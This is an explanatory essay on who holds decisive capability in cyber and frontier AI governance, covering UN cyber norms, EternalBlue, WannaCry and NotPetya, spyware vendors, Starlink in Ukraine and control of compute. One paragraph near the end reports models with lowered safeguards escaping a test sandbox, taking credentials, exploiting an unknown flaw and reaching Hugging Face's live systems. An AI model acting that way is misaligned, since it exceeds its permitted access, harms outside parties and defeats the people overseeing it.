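# Private Companies and States as Holders of Decisive Capability in Cyber and Frontier AI Governance

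## What the UN cyber talks, the industry accords and the UN's work on AI are

Governments have tried to reach international agreements on computer networks and advanced artificial intelligence, two technologies in which private companies hold much of the power. In cyberspace, states run the main offensive operations, which break into, spy on or damage other people's computer systems, while companies own most of the networks and write most of the software. In frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a handful of companies called frontier labs build and hold the systems, and states have to act through them. This difference affects who should negotiate an agreement and whom it should bind, because a pledge not to do something has value only if whoever makes it could otherwise do it. It therefore matters which actor has decisive capability, meaning the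 ability to carry out or withhold the act that the agreement governs.

Governments have discussed cyber issues at the United Nations since 1998. The UN created its two forums on AI only in August 2025. In between, Microsoft, a group of technology companies and the French president each launched their own initiative.

### The UN cyber talks

Russia put the subject on the UN's agenda with a draft resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly body for disarmament and international security. Broeders and van den Berg's *Governing Cyberspace* (2020) explains that Russia feared an arms race and wanted a treaty to ban information weapons. *UN Norms*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, says Russia was far behind the United States in the military use of the technology and hoped to constrain it. Western governments saw no need for special law.

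The UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), adopted in December 1998, only invites member states to send the Secretary-General their views on information security, on how to define its basic terms, and on whether international principles would be advisable. It falls far short of a treaty and contains no rules of conduct.

The work then passed to Groups of Governmental Experts, panels drawn from a limited number of states that study a difficult subject and try to agree on a report. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* counts six groups between 2004 and 2021 (ICT, the UN's usual term, stands for information and communications technologies). According to RUSI, the first group failed because of American opposition. The second produced a short work programme in 2010, and the third agreed in 2013 that international law applies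 to what states do with ICTs.

The group that reported in 2015 went furthest. Its members came from 20 states, among them China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the list of names in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) is one of diplomats, regulators, police and defence officials, with nobody from a company. They recommended eleven norms of responsible behaviour. Eight ask states to do something:

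- cooperate to keep ICTs stable and secure;
- weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to tell who was behind it;
- exchange information and prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICTs;
- respect human rights online;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- answer other states' requests for help;
- keep the supply chain for ICT products sound;
- encourage the reporting of software flaws.

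The other three are prohibitions. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, should not damage critical infrastructure, and should not attack another state's computer emergency response teams or misuse their own.

Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state "should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity" that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages such infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. All eleven norms have "States" or "a State" as their subject, so a software company can neither break nor comply with one. This holds even where companies do most of the work. Manufacturers assemble the supply chain and software makers fix flaws, but under the norms, states should take "reasonable steps" to secure the supply chain and should encourage the reporting of flaws.

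The norms are also not legally binding on states. The experts called them "voluntary, non-binding" and added that they do not seek to prohibit anything international law otherwise permits. In December 2015 another Assembly resolution, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015), called on all members to be guided by the report. That gave the norms the backing of the whole membership without making them an obligation. Older law does bind states, above all the UN Charter, which limits the use of force. Some of the eleven norms restate such law, so a single operation could violate both a norm and the law.

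Governments seldom make that accusation. NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017 and that several governments blamed on Russia, caused roughly $10 billion in damage. Broeders and van den Berg observe that no state was willing to call it a violation of international law. Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, goes further and describes the norms as "perfunctory, self-evident truths" enforced only by the embarrassment of public blame. Devanny thinks the planting of malware in other countries' infrastructure for later use has worsened since 2015, but this is a judgement rather than a count, and it leaves open how states would have behaved without the norms. The texts themselves, however, plainly lack any means of enforcement.

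Talks in the next group of experts broke down in June 2017 over how existing law applies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States wanted to begin spelling out what self-defence and state responsibility mean in cyberspace, including countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps a state may take in response to another state's wrongful act), while others said it was too early. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) lists Cuba and, reportedly, Russia and China among the states that rejected the draft, and accuses them of politicising settled law.

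Russia and China had long made the objectors' case that direct references to the law of armed conflict would legitimise conflict in a domain that should stay peaceful. RUSI's commentary calls the idea of a peaceful zone absurd coming from those two countries, but adds that some Western powers did not mind the impasse because it left them free to act. Both accounts describe a dispute between governments over what governments may do.

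In 2018 the Assembly passed two competing resolutions. The American resolution set up a sixth group of experts, and the Russian one set up an open-ended working group that every member state could join. Both bodies reached consensus in 2021, but running them side by side raised doubts about coherence and stretched the smaller delegations, according to *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A second working group then met from 2021 to July 2025, with no expert group alongside it. In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states reaffirmed the eleven norms and added none. RUSI considers the 2015 agreement the most the whole effort has achieved, and it is hard to find anything in the later reports that contradicts this.

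The working group's lasting product was its successor, the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on ICT security that is open to all member states and reports to the First Committee. It held its organisational session in March 2026 and elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, as chair for two years, as reported in Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. Its mandate covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures (such as a directory of whom to call in a crisis) and help for states with weak defences. It holds one week of plenary meetings and one week of thematic group meetings each year, and a conference reviews its work every five years. The first thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

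The thematic groups can draft recommendations, and the plenary can adopt them by consensus, so any one government can block them. States have left open the possibility of new binding obligations, though most see no need for a new treaty. Companies can take part only in a "strictly consultative" role.

The UN cyber talks have never dealt fully with several of the hardest subjects. A different UN body handles cybercrime, which now has its own convention. Negotiators routinely exclude espionage. They have discussed offensive operations only in general terms because, in RUSI's reading, no major power is willing to give them up.

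At this forum's first plenary, in July 2026, states including France, Japan and Brazil described AI as a force multiplier for attackers, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Delegations also asked the forum not to duplicate the UN's separate work on AI governance.

### Three initiatives from outside the UN

While the expert groups stalled, others tried to act as norm entrepreneurs, meaning actors that promote a new standard of behaviour for others to adopt.

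In February 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty that would commit governments to spare civilians and technology companies from cyberattacks in peacetime.

Microsoft and more than thirty other companies launched the Cybersecurity Tech Accord in April 2018. In this industry accord, a voluntary public commitment that no outside body enforces, the companies promised to protect their customers and not to help governments attack them.

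Emmanuel Macron, the French president, launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018. He asked states, companies and civil-society organisations to endorse the same set of voluntary principles.

### The UN's AI Panel and Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. Its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) confines both to the non-military domain.

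The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. UN staff may not sit on the Panel. The Assembly did not exclude people who work at AI companies, but every candidate must disclose financial and professional interests. The Panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can tell governments what the evidence shows about a danger, but it has no mandate to tell them or frontier labs how to respond.

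The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of at most two days, for governments and "all relevant stakeholders". The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The agenda includes safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open models and the shortage of computing power in poorer countries. The Panel presents its report there, and two co-chairs write a summary of the discussion. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) calls the Dialogue a "non-negotiating format", and nothing in the Dialogue's mandate allows it to adopt a rule. López, who chairs the Global Mechanism, also co-chaired the first Dialogue.

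The Dialogue comes closest to a decision in 2027, when its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These are to serve as input to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Companies may speak in the Dialogue's plenary, but governments negotiate the common understandings and only have to take other contributions into account. Unlike the Global Mechanism, the Panel and the Dialogue are not permanent, and the same review may decide whether they continue in their present form.

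Camelli and de Mooij want it to do more. They propose a roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate, including a common framework for testing frontier models. They also want technology companies to take part because, they argue, a few of them control the vast majority of frontier capabilities, data and computing power.

### Capability, ownership and authority

That argument, like much of the debate in both fields, moves quickly from what companies control to where they should have a seat. It helps to distinguish between having a capability, owning the infrastructure it runs on or against, and having legal authority over that infrastructure or its owner.

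Suppose an intelligence service breaks into a hospital's records, which are stored on a rented server in a third country. The service has the capability, but a cloud company owns the server. The state where the server is located has authority over it, since UN experts agreed in 2015 that states have jurisdiction over the ICT infrastructure on their territory, whoever owns it. The company's home state may also have a claim on the company. An agreement to stop such break-ins needs the promise of the government that runs the service, because the cloud company's signature would not stop the service.

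Whether states or companies hold the decisive capability depends on which act an agreement covers. If the agreement covers repairing the flaw through which the service got in, the software's maker holds that capability, because only the maker can readily issue the fix.

Capability and authority are divided differently again with a frontier model. The lab can train the model, release it or hold it back, though it may do so on another company's chips. The host state, where the lab has its seat and whose law therefore governs it, has authority over the lab, but passing a law does not give the state the ability to build such a model. How effective its authority is depends on whether the lab obeys and whether officials know enough to give the right order. Some governments control their companies so completely that, as RUSI notes, they see them as mere appendages of the state, and in those countries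 there is almost no distinction between capability and authority.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some think states should negotiate with one another and then make their companies comply. Others want companies to take part in the negotiations, because companies have the knowledge and much of the control. Still others hope companies will bind themselves through public commitments that need no treaty.

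## Who holds offensive capability and who owns the infrastructure in cyberspace

People on every side of that argument tend to assume that states hold the offensive capability in cyberspace and companies own the infrastructure, which is a fair first approximation. Broeders and van den Berg place military and intelligence functions firmly with states, and some parts of internet governance firmly with companies and engineers. According to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026), a law firm's note on recent American policy, the private sector holds the "vast majority" of the world's online infrastructure.

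Offensive cyber capability consists of people, tools and access, which rarely all have the same owner. A government may build some of these, buy others and steal the rest.

### What an operation needs

A serious operation draws on six things.

| Part | What it is | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A mistake in a product that lets an outsider do something its maker never intended | The maker creates it by accident; agencies, contractors, independent researchers and criminals find it |
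| Exploit | Code that turns the flaw into a working break-in | Intelligence agencies, contractors, spyware vendors, some criminals |
| Access | A route to the target, such as a stolen password or a corrupted software update | The attackers, usually by way of some company's product |
| Operators | The people who run the intrusion | Military and intelligence units, contractors, criminal groups |
| Intelligence | Knowledge of which machines matter and what they do | Mostly states, when the target is a specific one |
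| Legal cover | Permission that shields the operators from prosecution | States |

Legal cover is the only part of offensive capability that must come from a state, and criminals can often do without it if they live where the police leave them alone. Software flaws and exploits are for sale, and AI models that find and exploit flaws may bring both within reach of many more people. Both are valuable to attackers. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that exploited flaws are the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords, in the break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigates.

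Intelligence about a target is harder to buy. Ransomware can spread to whatever machines it reaches, but switching off a city's electricity requires knowledge of a particular grid operator's equipment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) attributes malware that caused blackouts in Ukraine to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. RUSI thinks perhaps fifty countries now have offensive capabilities, and probably not all of them can produce every part at home.

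### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The history of one American exploit shows who could have changed the outcome at each stage.

EternalBlue attacked SMBv1, an old Windows system for sharing files across a network. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017) describes the flaw as trivial. It says the code squeezed a 32-bit number into a 16-bit space, which let an attacker overload the file-sharing service and run malicious code. Microsoft had written the bug and could have caught it first, but the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, turned it into an exploit.

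The NSA used the hacking tool EternalBlue for more than five years. Former employees described the period to the Washington Post, in a story the Daily Herald also ran as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. One compared the intelligence haul to "fishing with dynamite". At first, operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for every target, because the tool tended to crash the computers it attacked. Some officials asked whether the flaw it exploited was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret.

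The NSA could have changed what followed by telling Microsoft about the EternalBlue flaw during the years it kept it secret. Its defenders had a serious argument for silence. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director, called the disclosure of every flaw "unilateral disarmament". Defenders could also point out that the NSA disclosed 91 percent of the flaws it found, according to its then director, a figure Schneier repeats in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*. But that figure counts minor and catastrophic flaws equally, and the EternalBlue flaw was among the remaining 9 percent.

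In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. How it got them is unclear, though former officials said they were identical to tools that an NSA contractor had taken. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later the group published EternalBlue, the tool the fix guarded against. Neither the NSA nor Microsoft could have protected Windows users alone, since the NSA knew what the group had and only Microsoft could repair Windows. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the disclosure process had worked and faulted senior officials for not telling the public how urgent the fix was. His view of the process seems too generous. It worked because the Shadow Brokers gave months of warning, when they could as easily have published EternalBlue first.

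Microsoft also held back a fix for Windows XP. It no longer supported XP, and it gave fixes for such old versions only to customers who paid for special support. The Register examined the files and found that the company had built the XP fix by mid-February. The company released it to everyone on 12 May, after the attack had begun. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had once bought this support, at $200 per desktop in the first year and rising to $800 by the third, until the health secretary cancelled the contract to save money.

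WannaCry, the malware that struck that day, used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine, locked users' files and demanded a ransom. The *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reports that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and forced the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments.

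The delayed XP fix mattered little to the NHS because most of its infected devices ran Windows 7. Microsoft had issued the March fix for that system, but nobody had installed it. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent out critical alerts in March and April. The Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether trusts had acted on them. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them act. The infected computers belonged to public hospitals, so the government could have prevented much of the damage by managing them better, even though it had nothing to do with the weapon.

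The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the attack to a hacking team sponsored by the North Korean government. A private individual, a security researcher, limited the damage on the first evening by activating a "kill switch" that stopped the malware from locking more devices.

NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. US prosecutors charged six officers of the same GRU unit over it and other attacks. In its first analysis of the malware, Microsoft (2017) traced some infections to the updater for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian company's tax software. These customers received the malware through routine updates from a supplier they trusted.

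Inside a network, NotPetya stole passwords and used them with ordinary Windows administration tools to copy itself to other machines. It also carried EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, but in an analysis that October, Microsoft (2017) described these as a fallback for when the other methods failed. The security firm NCC Group warned at the time that patching alone would not stop the spread.

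NotPetya would therefore probably have done great harm even if the NSA had told Microsoft about EternalBlue years earlier. Better security at M.E.Doc might have kept the malware out of its updates, and victims who restricted their administrator accounts might have contained it. Otherwise, the Russian government decided whether the attack happened. Three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion. One of them, the Heritage Valley hospital network in Pennsylvania, went about a week without the systems it used for cardiology, radiology and surgery.

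Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), which Brad Smith wrote two days after WannaCry struck, accepted that Microsoft had the "first responsibility" to act and added that customers had to keep their systems updated. Smith also blamed governments, comparing the leak behind WannaCry to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and called for a rule that they report flaws to software makers rather than stockpile them. The comparison fits the theft better than the remedy, because a software update can protect against a stolen exploit and nothing similar protects against a stolen missile. Smith's rule would have given Microsoft years more to fix the flaw that WannaCry used, but it would have done little about the stolen passwords and corrupted updates behind NotPetya.

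### Spyware vendors, contractors and brokers

The common view that governments build or sponsor cyberweapons holds for EternalBlue but fits more recent figures less well. Each year, Google's threat intelligence group counts zero-days, software flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has published a fix. It found 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023.

For 42 of the 90, Google could say who was behind the attacks. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) gives the breakdown:

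- 18 went to confirmed or likely commercial surveillance vendors, companies that sell spyware and the exploits behind it, mostly to governments;
- 15 went to confirmed or likely state espionage groups;
- nine went to criminals after money.

It was the first year since Google began counting that the vendors ranked above the state groups. China still used the most of any state, at least ten.

The lead is so small that a handful more attributions could reverse it, and Google could not attribute 48 of the flaws, more than half the total. Its analysts combined their own research with public reporting that they could not always confirm, and they counted only flaws that someone had detected and disclosed by the end of the year.

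Google's method may also favour the vendors in two ways. It counts flaws rather than attacks, and several of the year's phone break-ins, a speciality of the vendors, chained three or more flaws to reach a single goal. State groups prefer routers, firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of a network. Most of these devices cannot run software that detects intruders, and Charrier and colleagues say Google's count for them is probably too low. However, vendors have also become better at hiding, which may lower their own total. The figures are good evidence that companies now supply a large share of the most valuable exploits, but not that they have overtaken states.

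Google's category covers the vendors "and/or their customers", so a police force or an intelligence service, rather than the vendor, may have used a flaw counted there. Clement Lecigne, a security engineer on the Google team, told The Record that most of the companies it tracks "primarily sell to nation-states". If that holds for most of the 18 cases, governments were the final users of the great majority of the zero-days that Google could attribute. The vendors have made it possible for more governments to take part, because a state without the engineers to break into a modern phone can now pay someone else to do it. The vendor can also refuse the sale, which gives it some control over which of these states get the capability.

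States with large programmes of their own also depend on companies, though the arrangements vary. US prosecutors charged the programmer Park Jin Hyok over WannaCry. He worked for Chosun Expo, which they describe as a front for the North Korean government and which also did ordinary programming for paying clients around the world. The Chinese contractor i-Soon had more independence. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged eight of its employees and two Chinese police officers, alleging that the company billed the security services $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. According to the indictment, the government requested some jobs, while in others i-Soon chose the victim itself and then looked for an agency to buy the data.

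Exploit brokers buy flaws and resell them, which can transfer a capability from one state's suppliers to another state. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager at Trenchant, the hacking-tools business of the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and selling them to a Russian broker. The material included at least eight exploit components meant only for the US government and selected allies. The broker advertised that its customers included the Russian government. As with EternalBlue, the United States lost control of tools meant for its own use, but this time a company had developed them.

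### American companies as licensed attackers

Companies in the United States lacked legal cover for offensive operations. Even if they knew exactly which server was attacking them, they could not lawfully break into it. The government began to change this in March 2026, when it promised in its cyber strategy to "unleash the private sector" (quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, 2026). In July Senator Mike Lee proposed reviving letters of marque, the licences that once allowed private ships to seize enemy vessels. Hackers would receive the new licences and share the proceeds with the government. On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), that lets vetted companies carry out surveillance and disruptive operations under federal supervision.

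The programme is more restrained than press coverage of "cyber privateers" suggested. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) explains that two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each action. Companies must pass security screening and may have to post a bond of at least $1 million. Targets must be foreign criminal groups with no government behind them (Baker McKenzie, 2026), which would have excluded the attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya.

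Hardy doubts that the best firms will join. The memorandum offers no obvious payment, and its legal basis is a law-enforcement exception in the main American anti-hacking statute. No court has yet extended that exception to private companies. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) also finds that the memorandum lacks details its success will depend on.

Supporters argue that the government lacks the capacity to do everything itself. Tom Uren, in an article that Hardy discusses, writes that the FBI can pursue only the most important criminal groups, while the NSA and the military's Cyber Command have other priorities. If Uren is right, one of the world's strongest cyber powers has too few operators of its own for everything it wants done, but companies have enough. They would supply much of the skill for operations that Washington permitted. An international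 promise by the United States could still cover such operations, because a state is generally legally responsible for people who act on its instructions, but officials would have to monitor their contractors closely.

### Companies in the war in Ukraine

Companies that sold no weapons affected what Ukraine could do in its war with Russia. Microsoft detected new destructive malware on Ukrainian networks hours before Russian tanks crossed the border on 24 February 2022. It alerted the government and, by its own account, updated its antivirus software to block the malware within three hours. Microsoft could help without negotiation because it could already see the networks it was protecting.

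Moving Ukraine's government data abroad required decisions by both the state and the companies. Ukrainian law had required government data to stay on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law a week before the invasion, and Microsoft, Amazon and others then helped ministries copy their records to data centres abroad. Amazon flew in suitcase-sized storage devices to do this. The move soon proved useful, because one of Russia's early cruise missiles hit a government data centre. It is harder to judge how much the companies contributed to Ukraine's defence overall, because much of the published evidence comes from the companies themselves, and Ukraine had spent years learning to defend itself against Russian hackers with support from allied governments.

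Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, gave a private owner more direct influence over the fighting in Ukraine. On the day of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked Musk for Starlink terminals, and the first arrived within days. Ukrainian units came to rely on them to communicate and fly drones.

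In September 2022 Ukraine asked for Starlink coverage near Crimea so that it could send naval drones against the Russian fleet, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused. The biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off a working service, but later corrected this to say that the service had never been active there and Musk had declined to turn it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also cited American sanctions on Crimea, so the law may have played some part in the decision. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive around Kherson in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

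Even on the undisputed facts, SpaceX decided whether an army could carry out an attack it had planned, and it did so without hacking anything or firing a shot. But the host state has comparable power if it chooses to use it. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave American officials a say through the contract. Ukraine had also been getting commercial satellite images from the American company Maxar through a government programme. In March 2025 the US government suspended that access, even though Maxar owned the satellites.

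### Which part of the claim holds

States hold the decisive capability for the largest destructive attacks. American prosecutors trace both WannaCry and NotPetya to teams that worked for governments, and no company could have stopped either attack by promising good behaviour. An agreement against such attacks therefore needs commitments from the governments that would otherwise order them.

An agreement to limit offensive cyber tools would also have to cover the vendors and brokers that sell them, because they can supply governments that have not signed it. It could do so directly or through the states that license these sellers and buy from them.

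Only Microsoft could repair Windows, but the computers that WannaCry locked belonged to hospitals, ministries, railways and thousands of others, who had to install the repair themselves. A company's ownership matters most when it runs a service day to day and can withdraw it, as SpaceX could. The norms that governments agreed in 2015 place no obligations on such a company, and a treaty among states would not have stopped Musk from refusing coverage near Crimea unless Washington had been willing to order SpaceX to provide it.

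## Who controls frontier AI, and how that differs from cyber

SpaceX could stop a Ukrainian attack because it ran the service that the attack depended on. Frontier labs exercise this kind of control over their models every day, since they decide what to build, what to block and who may use it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, concludes that companies rather than states increasingly control access to computing power, access to frontier models and the direction of research. Most of the evidence supports this conclusion, but governments have much more control over some of the inputs to a model, above all chips, than over others.

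### Chips, data centres and capital

Labs train frontier models on huge numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia supplies most of the AI computing power that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own, while Google relies mainly on chips it designs itself, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's resources. None of these companies controls the whole supply chain. Even the most advanced economies rely on chips and chipmaking equipment from abroad, as the Washington think tank CNAS notes in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

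A state that controls a key point in that chain can hold back a rival's AI development. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that the controls limit the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's best means of catching up with Nvidia by 2030. By one estimate, more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips still reached China in 2024, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions needed to come close to the American total.

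Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading labs, own very little and rent nearly everything they use, partly from competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its own lab, Google DeepMind, builds rival models. The table shows each lab's computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

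| Lab | Estimate, December 2025 | Likely range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Mostly Meta's own |
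| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Mostly its own |

These figures add up to about 6 million, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. The frontier labs are less dominant than the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the five labs' combined share of AI compute at under half. The rest runs smaller developers' models and other systems, such as those that choose what people see on Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry, so their share will probably rise.

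Governments own little of this hardware. In the large systems that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers, companies' share of capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20 percent. A government can still delay a data centre by refusing planning permission or a grid connection, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees both constraints tightening in the United States.

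Few governments could match the companies' spending. Carnegie expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of US economic output. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Those figures exaggerate the difference because Chinese state funds have also put an estimated $184 billion into the country's AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz. The Chinese government has a degree of control over capital that the US government lacks.

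### What the 90 percent figure measures

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) states that the United States and China "control about ninety per cent" of the computing power behind frontier AI. The figure comes from CNAS, which says only that the computing power "is in" the two countries. CNAS relied on Epoch AI data from May 2025, which placed about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters in the United States and 15 percent in China.

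The figure is a year and a half old and describes where the machines are located, not who owns or directs them. The dataset also covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. Epoch AI believed the overall distribution was broadly representative, but it has since retired the data.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They can use more than that, since the estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. The United States has five times as much computing power located within its borders as China does, and its five largest owners have more than ten times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

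A second 90 percent figure comes closer to measuring control. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites Oxford researchers who found that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Only 32 countries host such centres.

China does much better on the models themselves. Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), which counts models it judges significant, whoever made them, lists 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones in 2025. Quartz's account of the institute's annual index gives 50 and 30, so the ratio is more reliable than either total. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Companies in the two countries made all fifty top-ranked models that Woodward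 and Rogoyski cite. Revenue is much less even, as Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

Still, the 90 percent figure is good enough for a government in any third country. That government has to buy or borrow frontier AI from companies that answer to another government.

### Researchers, training, weights, safeguards and release

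AI researchers have moved to the companies that have the money and the chips. About 70 percent of people who complete a doctorate in AI now go into industry, compared with about 20 percent two decades ago, according to a draft of *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025). The United States has more of these researchers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. A government has some influence over where they work, through visa policy, but much less over what they work on.

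The lab controls almost all of training. Its staff choose the data, the size of the model and the tests, and outsiders learn only what the lab tells them or what they can infer. Labs used to publish how many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) their models had, but frontier labs no longer do.

Those numbers, also called weights, are the finished product. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the lab's help or consent. Most American frontier labs therefore keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, while makers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect,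 and left the secrecy of the weights largely up to the labs.

Labs also add the safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and can remove them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test. The company had reduced their safeguards and put them in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained login credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the description, used in many news reports, of the models as having gone rogue, because it moves the blame away from the people who lowered the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. A lab can do damage with a model it has not released, so an agreement that covered only release would miss part of the danger.

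Labs also normally decide whether to release a model, but the host state can overrule them. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every user.

### Chesterman on public authority and private power

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, has made the best-known case that all this leaves governments with the wrong tools. His *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private, rather than between East and West or North and South. Governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground to rivals, and when they go to court, the companies' lawyers outmatch theirs. Chesterman calls it a tragedy that users, who have an interest in restraining AI, lack the leverage to do so, while the companies that have it lack an incentive to accept limits that would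 reduce their profits.

The later essay, *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), makes the argument more precisely in a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. Maas uses the word "we" more than 400 times, often to say what "we" should do about AI. Chesterman objects that the word hides the differences between states, international institutions and companies, which hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use it for a common end. States have authority, but it "no longer maps neatly" onto the sources of power that matter most, because private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

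The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 reflects the mismatch. In it, governments commit to keeping their technology laws in line with international human rights law, but they only "call on" companies to respect human rights.

Chesterman also concedes that states can regulate markets, restrict strategic inputs and impose costs on firms. American chip controls have limited who can develop frontier systems. China broke up its technology companies between 2020 and 2023, splitting Alibaba into six parts and erasing trillions of dollars in market value. A state could go further and nationalise a lab. Chesterman compares today's technology firms to the East India Company, which once controlled half of world trade and had its own army. Britain dissolved it by an Act of Parliament in 1858 and transferred its territories and troops to the Crown.

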